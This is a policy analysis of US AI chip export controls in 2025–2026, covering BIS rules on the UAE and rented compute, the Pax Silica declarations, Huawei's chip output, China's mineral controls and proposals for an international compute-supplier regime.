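For a year it was unclear whether even the older controls on Chinese-owned companies abroad still applied. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) told exporters that they did. But NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* says the May 2025 decision created an opening for sales to these companies, and that it is unclear how many chips were sold this way. On 31 May 2026 the Commerce Department published guidance that it would enforce licence requirements for these companies, but it did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had.

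### The UAE's new status

The UAE is the clearest case of a state moving from restriction to access. On 10 July 2026 BIS removed it from the D groups for missile technology and for chemical and biological goods, and added it to group A:5, whose members can receive many controlled goods without individual licences. India, which has had the same status since 2018, first joined three supplier regimes, but the UAE has joined none.

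*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), the notice of the change, reproduces part of the table in which BIS sorts favoured countries. Four of the table's columns correspond to Wassenaar, the MTCR, the Australia Group and the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), but BIS leaves out members it distrusts. Russia is missing from the Wassenaar, MTCR and NSG columns, and China is missing from the NSG column. American licensing rules therefore do not treat China as a full member of the NSG.

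When the UAE left Country Group D:4, the licence requirement for chip exports to it would normally have ended. BIS kept the requirement but exempted the UAE government and named companies. Some of these companies are American AI firms and their subsidiaries. Two are based in the UAE and must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again for approval.

BIS justified the change by citing military cooperation, more than $1 trillion of UAE investment in the United States, and the UAE's own system of export controls. BIS also has an export control officer there who works with local authorities to watch for smuggling. BIS also said in its announcement that the UAE had reaffirmed a promise to match its domestic AI investments with investments in American AI infrastructure.

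Argentina and Brazil gave up missiles to join the MTCR. The UAE offered money, a military partnership and help with enforcement, and received chips but no vote on the controls.

### The rule of 16 November 2026

BIS released its next major rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, on 16 November 2026. The rule took effect three days later and formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk that buyers will divert chips to China. Chips going to about 40 countries already needed licences, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

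US-based companies are exempt in all five countries if their suppliers report monthly what they shipped and to whom. American cloud companies can therefore keep expanding in Singapore while local operators wait for licences. The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* calls this a "two-tier operating environment".

When BIS reviews a licence application, it considers how well the destination's export controls work and how closely its government cooperates on enforcement, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Supplier regimes consider similar factors when a government applies to join. Satisfying BIS, however, only improves the chance that a country's companies will get licences.

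The commerce secretary can also add countries to the list after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). The department plans to watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and could restrict imports from them or put companies on its blacklist, the Entity List.

The other main part of the rule concerns companies that cannot buy chips but can rent time on them. BIS had previously advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user. Chinese technology companies could therefore use chips in Southeast Asia that American rules barred them from buying.

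A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of compute to companies based in China, Macau or another D:5 country. BIS measures the amount in total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used to train AI models, performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 16,000. The threshold is 12 million, and

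12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips

*BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that agrees with this.

Suppose a Thai company rents 500 H100s to a firm based in Shanghai. That is 8 million TPP, which is below the threshold. If the company rents the same firm another 500 at a second site and links the two sites so that they work as one, the total is 16 million and the control applies. It can also apply to chips already installed, and operators that were already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Systems that only recommend products or content, as online shops and social media do, are exempt if the operator files a report.

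Suppliers must find out who a data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the operator cannot or will not say, BIS presumes the supplier knew about the forbidden use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The control also covers rentals to a company outside China that trains AI models for a Chinese company.

BIS may not have the legal power to control remote access to advanced chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access, apparently because it thought existing law did not cover it. The law firm also sees signs of a split within the government, since BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. If a court agreed that BIS had overreached, it might strike down the control on rented compute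 but leave the licences for the five countries in place.

CNA's *Singapore assessing impact of new US chip export controls* reports that Singapore's ministries were studying the new controls and looking for ways to "facilitate trusted access" for local companies. Singapore had already been investigating Megaspeed, a local cloud company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, over suspected false declarations about servers. In CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*, the minister Josephine Teo says that the investigation began in February 2025 and that Singapore asked the United States for help. The American server maker Supermicro provided very little information, and Singapore told its American counterparts so. Sharing information about suspicious buyers is a basic function of the older export-control regimes, but Singapore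 and the United States found it difficult even though they cooperate closely on technology.

Malaysia's trade minister announced shortly before the rule came out that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. The Rio Times' *US Rule Targets AI Chip Shipments to Brazil* (2026) found no immediate statement from Brazil's government. Brazil has belonged for three decades to the MTCR and the NSG, neither of which covers AI chips. Its inclusion among the five countries suggests that the trust it earned on missiles and reactors does not extend to computing.

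### Two declarations

Pax Silica is the nearest thing to a club of chip suppliers. Its first signers were the United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia, whose representatives met in Washington in December 2025. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who leads the initiative, signed the founding declaration with Japan's ambassador on 11 December, according to The Standard's *US launches pact for AI supply chains to face China* (2025). The UAE and the Netherlands took part in the first summit without signing. Qatar, the UAE and India joined later.

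*США створюють коаліцію Pax Silica для ізоляції Китаю щодо АІ-технологій*, an article in the Ukrainian magazine Компьютерное Обозрение, summarises the main clauses of Pax Silica's founding declaration. The signers recognise that reliable supply chains matter to their shared economic security. They encourage partnerships in many sectors, including software, AI models, chips, minerals, transport and energy. They want to reduce "excessive dependencies" and build ties with suppliers that follow fair market practices, and stress the need to counter "non-market practices". These clauses state common aims and do not oblige a signer to refuse a sale.

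Ten participants went further on 15 November 2026, when the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE signed the San Francisco Declaration. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints the preamble, which has nine clauses:

- The first five concern the value of trusted partnerships and diversified supply chains, and the link between economic and national security.
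- The sixth calls for coordinated efforts against economic coercion, supply disruptions and non-market policies.
- The seventh reaffirms cooperation in enforcing the signers' "respective policies" to protect sensitive technologies.
- The eighth sets up working groups.
- The ninth says that this work needs a shared understanding of basic concepts, which the rest of the declaration then defines.

The seventh clause comes closest to export control, but signers agree only to help each other enforce their "respective" rules, so the clause adds nothing where a signer has no rule of its own.

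The declaration then defines the critical infrastructure and sensitive technologies that the signers will protect. Critical infrastructure means ports, transport, communications, energy and computer networks. Sensitive technologies are goods, software, materials and knowledge that, if stolen or acquired, would give "hostile actors" a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage over the signers. The document does not name China (Tseng, 2026, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*).

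Under this definition, two signers could disagree about whether a given chip gives someone "undue economic leverage", whereas an official in any MTCR member state can check whether a rocket is covered by that regime's thresholds of 500 kilograms and 300 kilometres. Unlike the older regimes' definitions, this one also depends on who the buyer is, and the signers have not agreed on a list of hostile actors. Its economic clause states openly a motive that SIPRI saw behind American chip controls, the wish to preserve a technological lead.

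| Feature | The four supplier regimes | Pax Silica's declarations | American chip rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control list | Common lists with technical limits | Broad categories | Detailed list, written by BIS |
| Licensing duty | Members license listed goods under their own laws | Cooperation in enforcing each signer's own policies | BIS licences, including for some sales between other countries |
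| Notice of refusals | Yes | None announced | None needed, since one government decides |
| No-undercut rule | In three of the four | None announced | None; BIS claims authority over foreign-made chips instead |
| Other states' say in the rules | Every member has a veto | Working groups | Public comments |

The five proposed working groups cover innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure trading hubs, and AI security. None is specifically about export licensing, although the last two could take it up. For now, Pax Silica holds meetings like those of a supplier regime, but the licensing rules come from BIS, which holds no such meetings.

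### Non-binding, broad and exclusive

The declarations are non-binding, as are the rules of all four supplier regimes, but the regimes' members write the common lists into national law. Pax Silica's weakness is that its signers have not yet agreed on anything specific enough to write into law. The State Department says the San Francisco Declaration begins a "working partnership" and that the working groups will turn shared principles into practice. It is too early to tell whether they will.

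A more serious problem is that Pax Silica also deals with ports, minerals, energy and the adoption of AI, so its members may find it hard to agree on which chips to control. This breadth does help with recruitment, since Qatar can contribute money and energy even though it makes no advanced chips. Like Wassenaar, Pax Silica has reversed the order that the theory of starting small predicts. Its members can still tighten the rules later, but states that joined for investment and access may resist.

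Members of the European Union (EU) have approached the group separately. The Netherlands, a leading maker of chip-making machines, attended the first summit but did not sign. Observers linked this to the EU's own interests, according to the Ukrainian magazine. Helberg told the Financial Times that the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission would sign the San Francisco Declaration the week after the first ten, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). If they do, some EU governments will have accepted commitments that others have not. This would matter more if the declaration required licences, because goods move freely inside the EU and a buyer could look for the member state with the weakest controls.

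Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, responded to the San Francisco signing by opposing ideological lines and closed groupings in AI. At the launch, the State Department had denied that the initiative was meant to isolate any country and said it aimed to reduce reliance on suppliers that could use their position to apply pressure, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The declaration names no country, which supports the denial, but BIS released a rule aimed mainly at Chinese companies the next day, which makes the denial less convincing.

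### Has co-option begun?

India, the UAE and Qatar were all in the middle group in January 2025 and had joined Pax Silica by November 2026. This looks like co-option. If joining had brought them access to chips, their treatment should have improved after they signed, and by more than that of states that did not sign.

| State | Chip licences after May 2025 | Pax Silica | Chip licences after November 2026 |
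|---|---|---|---|
| India | Not required for most buyers | Joined in February 2026 | Not required for most buyers |
| UAE | Required | Joined after the first summit | Required, except for the government and approved companies |
| Qatar | Required | Joined after the first summit | Required |
| Singapore | Not required for most buyers | Founding signer | Required, except for American companies |
| Malaysia | Not required for most buyers | Not among the San Francisco signers | Required, except for American companies |
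| Brazil | Not required for most buyers | Not among the San Francisco signers | Required, except for American companies |

Only the UAE's treatment improved after it joined Pax Silica, and BIS traced that change to an agreement of May 2025, seven months before Pax Silica existed. India's relief came nine months before it joined. Exports to Qatar still need licences because neither of the 2026 rules lifted that requirement.

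Singapore and Malaysia provide the best comparison. They are neighbours with large data-centre industries, and BIS treated them alike in May 2025 and again in November 2026, although Singapore had signed both declarations. BIS put Singapore on the list one day after it signed the San Francisco Declaration. Singapore's export controls, which Albright and colleagues rank fifth in the world, did not keep it off the list either. A trading hub with good laws can still be a convenient route for smugglers, and BIS was judging where chips might end up.

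Membership did not exempt Israel, another founding signer, either. The November rule makes it harder for chip factories to ship certain advanced chips unless BIS has approved or authorised the company that designed them. According to Holland & Knight, Israeli designers cannot qualify as "authorized" because Israel is in neither of the two country groups the rule favours, so they face disruption unless BIS has already approved them. India belongs to one of those groups, A:5, through the status it received in 2018. If joining the older regimes helped India get that status, it may have done more for Indian companies under this rule than joining Pax Silica did.

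There is more evidence that former targets are helping to apply the rules. Singapore is investigating Megaspeed, Malaysia is making data centres report their chips, and the UAE works with an American officer to stop smuggling. But none of them needed Pax Silica to do this, and none has a vote on which chips need licences or which countries go on the list. In the older regimes' terms, these states are closer to adherents than to members. The MTCR's adherents at least promise to follow guidelines that a group of states agreed on, whereas BIS can rewrite the chip rules by itself, as it did four times between October 2022 and November 2026.

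## China as a candidate: chip supply, countermeasures and diplomacy

When China joined the NSG in 2004, it could build reactors for customers that other members refused, and the United States supported its application. Washington might have a similar reason to want China in a compute-supplier regime if Chinese firms could sell AI chips to buyers that the members turn away.

NSG members wanted China to stop supplying Pakistan, whereas the United States mainly wants other suppliers to stop selling to China. Members of a chip regime could admit China and still refuse it chips, but they would be asking China to help run controls that apply mainly to China.

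### How many chips Huawei makes

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series. Estimates of its output differ widely. The US Commerce Department said in June 2025 that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the research firm SemiAnalysis projected 805,000 Ascend chips.

Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls in the US government before moving to the Council on Foreign Relations, sets out two cases in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025). His middle case takes the highest of the usual public estimates and assumes growth, and his high case doubles every figure. He then multiplies the number of chips by their processing power, using Huawei's and Nvidia's published product plans.

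Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in computing, based its 2026 estimate on how much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) Huawei could get from each source and how many chips that memory would support. The best AI chips need HBM, which consists of stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data, and Huawei is short of it.

| Estimate | Basis | Chips in 2025 | Chips in 2026 | Computing power in 2026, as a share of Nvidia's |
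|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | Official statement, for all of China | 200,000 | – | – |
| SemiAnalysis, as reported by The Decoder | Shipment forecast | 805,000 | – | – |
| McGuire, middle case | Top of the usual public estimates, then growth | 400,000 | 1 million | Under 3% |
| McGuire, high case | Double the middle case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4% |
| Epoch AI | Memory supply, source by source | 800,000 | 1.5 million | Under 4% |

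The share hardly depends on which count is right, because Nvidia makes several times as many chips and each has far more processing power. Epoch AI estimates that the processing power of Nvidia's 2026 output will be equal to 23 million of its H100 chips, and Huawei's to 880,000. McGuire was arguing against looser controls, but his high case, which he chose to favour Huawei, gives nearly the same share as Epoch AI's estimate. These are comparisons on paper, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei's less mature software makes the real gap wider. When the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still had to go back to Nvidia chips.

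Many Ascends also depend on foreign parts. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made nearly 3 million Ascend processors for Huawei in 2023 and 2024 in breach of the controls, and Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before the United States restricted it in December 2024. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Of the 1.5 million Ascends it expects that year, about 510,000 will use stockpiled or smuggled memory, 750,000 will use a slower kind that Chinese firms can make, and only 240,000 will use Chinese HBM.

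Processor manufacturing is a smaller obstacle than it was. SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, would raise its advanced capacity from 45,000 silicon wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027, and estimated that Ascend production needed at most 20,000. But SMIC gets fewer working chips from each wafer than TSMC does. According to Tom's Hardware, SMIC also takes about eight months to turn a wafer into a finished Ascend chip, while TSMC takes about three months for similar work.

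### When China might supply itself

If Huawei has only Chinese HBM, Epoch AI expects it to make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's output. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory plants, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million in 2030. That would still be less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

Chip-making machines are a longer-term constraint. McGuire (2025) told Congress in *Protecting the Foundation* that a factory using only Chinese equipment could probably make nothing better than the kind of chip that first went on sale in 2004. He cited a forecast by the head of ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced machines, that China would need 10 to 15 years to match them. China's progress also depends on other governments, because Dutch and Japanese firms still service machines in advanced Chinese factories. McGuire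 thinks China could not keep some of these machines running without ASML's help.

Comparing Huawei's output with Nvidia's is a good way to judge which country can train the largest models, but it is less useful for judging whether China could undermine a supplier regime, because a buyer that has been refused chips may need only a small number. BIS's November 2026 rule on rented compute sets its threshold at the equivalent of 750 H100s. An Ascend 950DT, the better of Huawei's two new versions, has about half the processing power of an H100, so about 1,500 of them, or one-thousandth of Huawei's estimated output for 2026, would reach the threshold.

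Price could also help Huawei abroad. Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT costs about $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 about $40,000. At those prices, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much processing power per dollar, but the two chips offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Memory bandwidth often matters more for running a finished model than for training one.

### Chips for other countries

Huawei has tried to sell its Ascend chips abroad without much visible success. In May 2025 a Malaysian minister announced the first deployment of Ascends outside China, but the government began playing it down within days (Fortune, 2025). Firstpost's *Huawei eyes AI chip foothold in foreign markets* describes other approaches that year. Potential buyers in the UAE showed no interest and the status of talks in Thailand was unclear, but a source called the talks with Saudi Arabia "advanced". Huawei had also discussed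 selling about 3,000 chips to Malaysia. In December 2025 McGuire found no evidence that any Chinese company owned and operated a data centre outside China with a large cluster of AI chips.

The deal with Malaysia would have been small. McGuire estimates that the best American chips were then about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, so 3,000 Ascends would have matched about 600 American chips. The United States was planning to sell 35,000 to the UAE alone. According to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), a Chinese critique of American policy, the UAE accepted American security conditions that included removing Huawei equipment. Washington thus kept a customer from Huawei by making a better offer. Members can compete with an outside supplier instead of admitting it, as long as they are willing to sell to its customers, an option the cartel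 account tends to leave out.

That approach would not work with buyers that members refuse to supply on principle, such as Iran, and China could supply those buyers. For now, China has a reason to keep its chips, because its own companies want more than Huawei can make. It therefore resembles the outsider in the earlier example that had too little to sell to be worth admitting.

This could change by 2030. In Epoch AI's optimistic forecast, Huawei's output that year is between about half and four-fifths of Nvidia's total output in 2026. If Chinese demand left some of those chips for export, members would have a reason to bargain that they lack today.

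### Licences for the H200

On 8 December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. The H200 is older than Nvidia's most advanced chips, but it has more than six times the processing power of the H20, the best chip that China could previously buy. In January 2026 BIS stopped refusing such sales by default and began to judge them case by case. The change covers chips with total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

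BIS required buyers to have procedures for complying with export rules, including screening their own customers, and required an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). Fudan University's critique also lists a ban on military use and a cap on sales. The US government also planned to collect a 25 percent fee.

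Between December 2025 and May 2026, Nvidia and AMD asked to sell 3.4 million chips to Chinese companies, and BIS approved 879,868, about a quarter, according to figures the House Foreign Affairs Committee published on 19 November 2026. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) lists 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies it says have links to China's armed forces.

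The H200 has about the same processing power as the H100. If AMD's chips count equally, the approvals come to roughly 880,000 H100-equivalents, which matches Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's total AI chip output in 2026. McGuire warned in December 2025 that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power in a year than it could otherwise make until 2028 or 2029.

Few of the approved chips have arrived. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) notes that the disclosure marks the orders as "not shipped". A Commerce Department official told the committee in July that shipments had begun but were very few, and Nvidia says it has since stopped them.

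The two governments seem to share responsibility for this. In *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent blamed a "paucity of orders" from Chinese companies while China builds its own industry. The AI Track's *Huawei Could Take 60% of China’s AI Chip Market*, a news summary that needs more caution, reports that American officials required Chinese buyers to use the chips only inside China, while Beijing told companies to keep Nvidia hardware for their operations abroad, so no order could satisfy both. McGuire thought China's earlier refusal to import H20s was a tactic to get better chips.

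Chinese policy also helped Huawei. The company expected AI chip sales of $12 billion in 2026, up from $7.5 billion the year before, according to *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). The size of the requests suggests that Chinese companies were keener to buy American chips than their government was to let them.

Partial sales weaken China's case for joining a regime even when few chips arrive, because China can expect to buy some chips without accepting any rules on its own exports. In the earlier example, grandfathering left the target with 4 to gain in access and 4 in status, and 7 to lose. If licences already provide half the access it wants, joining adds only 2 in access, so the total gain falls to 6 and the target stays out.

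Licences can be withdrawn at any time, which should make a more secure arrangement attractive to China, but Brazil's experience with its launcher shows that membership does not guarantee access. China may also expect better chips if it waits. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that President Trump suggested selling China Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the best.

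The United States may prefer this arrangement too. Fudan University's critique argues that a complete cut-off could speed up China's efforts to replace American chips, while limits on volume and performance could keep the country a "long-term follower". If so, Washington can try to keep China behind through licences it controls alone, and would gain little by giving China a vote on them.

### China's controls on minerals

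China has also restricted exports of materials that chipmakers and weapons manufacturers need. Its commerce ministry announced the main controls in three steps.

| Announced | Control | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Ban on dual-use exports to US military users or for military purposes | In force |
| December 2024 | Ban in principle on sending gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States; stricter checks on graphite | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
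| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths | In force |
| October 2025 | Licences for five more rare earths, and control of some foreign products made with Chinese rare earths | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

Rare earths are a group of metals used in powerful magnets and other products. The licences still in force cover dysprosium and terbium, which manufacturers use in the magnets of electric cars and missiles, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

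The October 2025 measures came a month after the United States extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Trump and Xi then met in South Korea, and both sides shelved their new measures. China suspended its controls for a year, along with its 2024 ban on mineral exports to the United States. As the suspensions neared their end in November 2026, the ministry extended each by two months. It extended the rare-earth suspension on 9 November, as The Straits Times reported in *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). BIS then released its rule on rented compute, and the ministry threatened countermeasures. A week after that threat, on 24 November, the ministry extended the minerals suspension.

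*China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, shows that the ministry suspended only one clause of the 2024 announcement. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, told VOA in *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that the general licensing requirements remain. China could therefore reimpose the ban quickly.

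Zhou Mi, a researcher at an institute for trade studies in Beijing, described the extension as "continued goodwill and flexibility" in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). He said the controls protect national security and help prevent greater global instability. Western governments justify their controls in much the same way. The timing suggests another motive, because China announced the 2024 ban after the Biden administration expanded its chip restrictions, and suspended it as part of a trade deal. The same doubt applies to American controls, since Washington was willing to license H200s for a fee.

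China's strength as a supplier varies by mineral. It produces 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium and about 80 percent of its natural graphite, but only 36 percent of its mined antimony, according to US Geological Survey estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). A ban on gallium would therefore be much harder to get around than one on antimony.

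China applies these controls alone, so they do not amount to a rival supplier regime. They look more like BIS's controls, since the suspended rules reach products made abroad with Chinese materials, much as American rules reach chips made abroad with American technology. When China copied the NSG's dual-use list in 1998, before joining that group, it was adopting rules about what to keep from third countries. It is now using similar methods against the United States, so the resemblance need not bring it closer to a shared regime.

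The minerals also give China leverage that the cartel account leaves out, because China can withhold what members need. Members can respond without giving China a seat. They can agree to a truce in which each side promises to restrict the other less, but this would not commit both sides to refusing the same buyers, as a shared regime would. They can also look for other suppliers, and Pax Silica's declared wish to reduce "excessive dependencies" points in that direction.

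### Agreements on AI safety

The United States and China have made more progress on AI risks than on chip supply. After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, they announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and said they would speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule on rented compute took effect. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. NDTV reported that the Chinese account included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI and quoted Xi as saying the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Neither the Chinese account nor Trump's opening remarks mentioned chips.

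None of these agreements requires either government to sell or withhold chips. An incident channel lets officials warn each other when something goes wrong, and the understanding on military decisions concerns how armed forces use systems they already have. Bessent said the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and called for the United States to keep its technological lead. The two governments can therefore cooperate on safety while the chip controls stay in place.

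Such talks could still make later bargaining over chips easier, since officials who exchange warnings about incidents may learn how much to trust each other. The early signs are mixed. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that talks on AI safety had probably become less likely because Chinese officials saw infighting in Washington and did not know whom to talk to. Zhu Feng, a dean at Nanjing University, called the Shenzhen meeting the friendliest of the year but told NDTV that it would not change the American decision to compete with China.

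### China's objection to export clubs

China objects to exclusive clubs as well as to the controls themselves. Since 2021 it has sponsored UN General Assembly resolutions on the peaceful uses of technology, using them to complain of undue restrictions on exports to developing countries. Its foreign ministry made a similar complaint about closed groupings after the San Francisco Declaration.

Fudan University's critique applies the objection to computing power. It discusses a BIS draft, withdrawn in March 2026, that would have set conditions according to the size of a purchase. Buyers of more than 1,000 advanced chips would probably have needed American approval before they could apply for a licence. For purchases of more than 200,000, the buyer's government would have had to give security assurances, and the buyer would have had to invest in American AI. The critique concludes that the United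 States "sets the rules, and captures the rents" while other countries use its computing power on its terms.

The argument has some merit, because no other government has a vote on BIS's rules. China's October 2025 rare-earth controls weaken it, since they too would have given one government authority over goods made in other countries. China has also set aside its objection to clubs before, when it applied to join the MTCR in 2004 after dismissing it as a Western club in 1998.

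China may find inspection harder to accept than membership. According to the critique, American checks on servers abroad threaten the host country's sovereignty and data security. If the screening account is right, members of a compute-supplier regime would want similar checks in China before admitting it.

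## Proposals for a compute-supplier regime and how far the precedents support them

China's attitude to inspection matters only for some of the proposed regimes, since several would exclude China by design. The proposals differ most over who would belong. Some would bind the allied countries that make chips and chip-making machines. Others would admit any state that accepts safety rules and reward it with access to chips. One draft agreement would put the United States and China jointly in charge from the start.

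### Allied suppliers against China

CSIS called for a successor to Wassenaar in 2022 partly out of commercial concern. American firms make only some of the machines in a chip factory. If Washington restricted those alone, Japanese, Korean and European companies could replace American parts with their own and keep selling to China. CSIS therefore wanted members to notify one another before exporting, agree on what to control and check end users abroad. A country would qualify by having a chip industry, regardless of its past conduct. To get partners to comply, CSIS relied largely on their need for American software and tools.

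*It Takes More Than Two to Tango*, published in Just Security, proposes that the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan jointly control exports of chip-making machines first and the rest of the supply chain later. The case for acting together rests on the failure of a 2023 agreement between the United States, Japan and the Netherlands to restrict deep ultraviolet lithography machines, which print circuits with light. The Dutch government did not require licences for the older models until September 2024. Chinese firms stockpiled them in the meantime and have since used them to print finer circuits in several passes.

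Two American bills would push allies towards such a group. The STRIDE Act would direct the secretary of state to work out a "shared set of objectives" with them, and Washington could also offer trade benefits. Taiwan has already promised in a trade agreement to add to its own law the American rule on foreign goods made with American technology.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) includes a threat against allies that do not match American export controls. Its draft of 27 March defines an "allied supplier country" as one that makes the covered machines and is not a "country of concern", a list that includes China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia. American officials would have 150 days to persuade these allies to match American controls, and could extend the deadline once by up to 90 days. If an ally still had not complied, the United States would itself control the ally's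 exports and the servicing of machines already in advanced Chinese factories. It could lift these controls once the ally complied, but would have to restore them if the ally later relaxed its rules. The law would exempt factories in China that foreign companies already own, a kind of grandfathering, and would expire after five years.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced both bills in late April 2026. Just Security compares the MATCH Act to the Battle Act of 1951, which threatened to end American aid to countries that let controlled goods reach the Soviet bloc. The Dutch cabinet opposes the MATCH Act as an infringement of sovereignty. A Chinese regulation issued in April also lets Beijing forbid foreign firms in China, including Dutch ones, to comply with "unjustified" foreign controls. Just Security argues that China would lose its grounds for using the regulation if allies adopted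 the controls themselves. That would address the legal problem, but China could still retaliate by withholding minerals.

This plan borrows from COCOM and, like COCOM, has no way for its target to join. The cases of Brazil, China and India therefore offer it little support.

### Access in return for safety rules

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which lets its parties sell nuclear material only to buyers under inspection. A new international agency would set safety rules for the largest AI training runs and check whether each state applied them. Members would export large quantities of the best chips only to states that passed, and a state that failed could try again. Belfield also mentions the four supplier regimes as analogues.

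The agreement would develop in four phases. Members would first give each advanced chip an identity number and record its owners, using reports from as few as six companies. They would then make each owner responsible for chips that go missing, and audit suppliers at random. In the third phase, they would require security features on the chips. One feature would locate a chip by timing its reply to a coded message, since a chip smuggled to China would take slightly longer to reply than one in Europe. Members would withhold chips from states outside the agency only in the last phase.

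In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) suggests a similar bargain with three commitments. Members would regulate advanced AI at home, share its benefits with states that would otherwise miss out, and stop outsiders from undercutting either effort. The United States and its democratic allies would form the core, but most states willing to keep the commitments could join. International inspectors and fellow members would check compliance, and a state that broke the rules could lose its membership and its access to chips.

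O'Keefe would start with something like COCOM and then add procedures to restrain the most powerful members. The current American chip rules lack any such restraint. He also warns that if members share too generously, a state could collect chips and model weights and then leave. That risk is a reason to give poorer members computing time, which the provider can cut off, instead of hardware. *The Open-Weight Paradox (2026)* adds that development banks could pay for the first controlled chips in public hospitals and schools.

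Both plans promise members access to the goods, which the four supplier regimes do not. India's 2008 waiver is a closer precedent, since it gave India access in return for inspection. But India chose which plants to open, and a state might similarly offer its commercial data centres for inspection and exclude its military ones.

### Rivals from the start

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, address a different danger in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They believe that AI much smarter than humans could cause human extinction, and they want to stop anyone from building it, so a regime that left out China would be pointless. In their estimate, if only the United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

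Their draft creates an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. Each can veto decisions, and other powerful states may join later. Any state may become a party without a seat on the council. The main obligations are:

- Parties ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and inspectors must approve those above 10²².
- Within 120 days, parties put every cluster larger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, in declared sites and submit a register of them. They update it every 90 days.
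- They give two weeks' notice before moving AI chips, and accept continuous monitoring of how the chips are used.

Sales of AI chips between parties have a presumption of approval, and sales to non-parties have a presumption of denial. Even a party needs the council's unanimous consent to buy chip-making machines, because the party might build an industry and then withdraw. The council can also cap the world's yearly chip production. Punishment begins with diplomacy and sanctions, and could extend to disrupting a project by other means.

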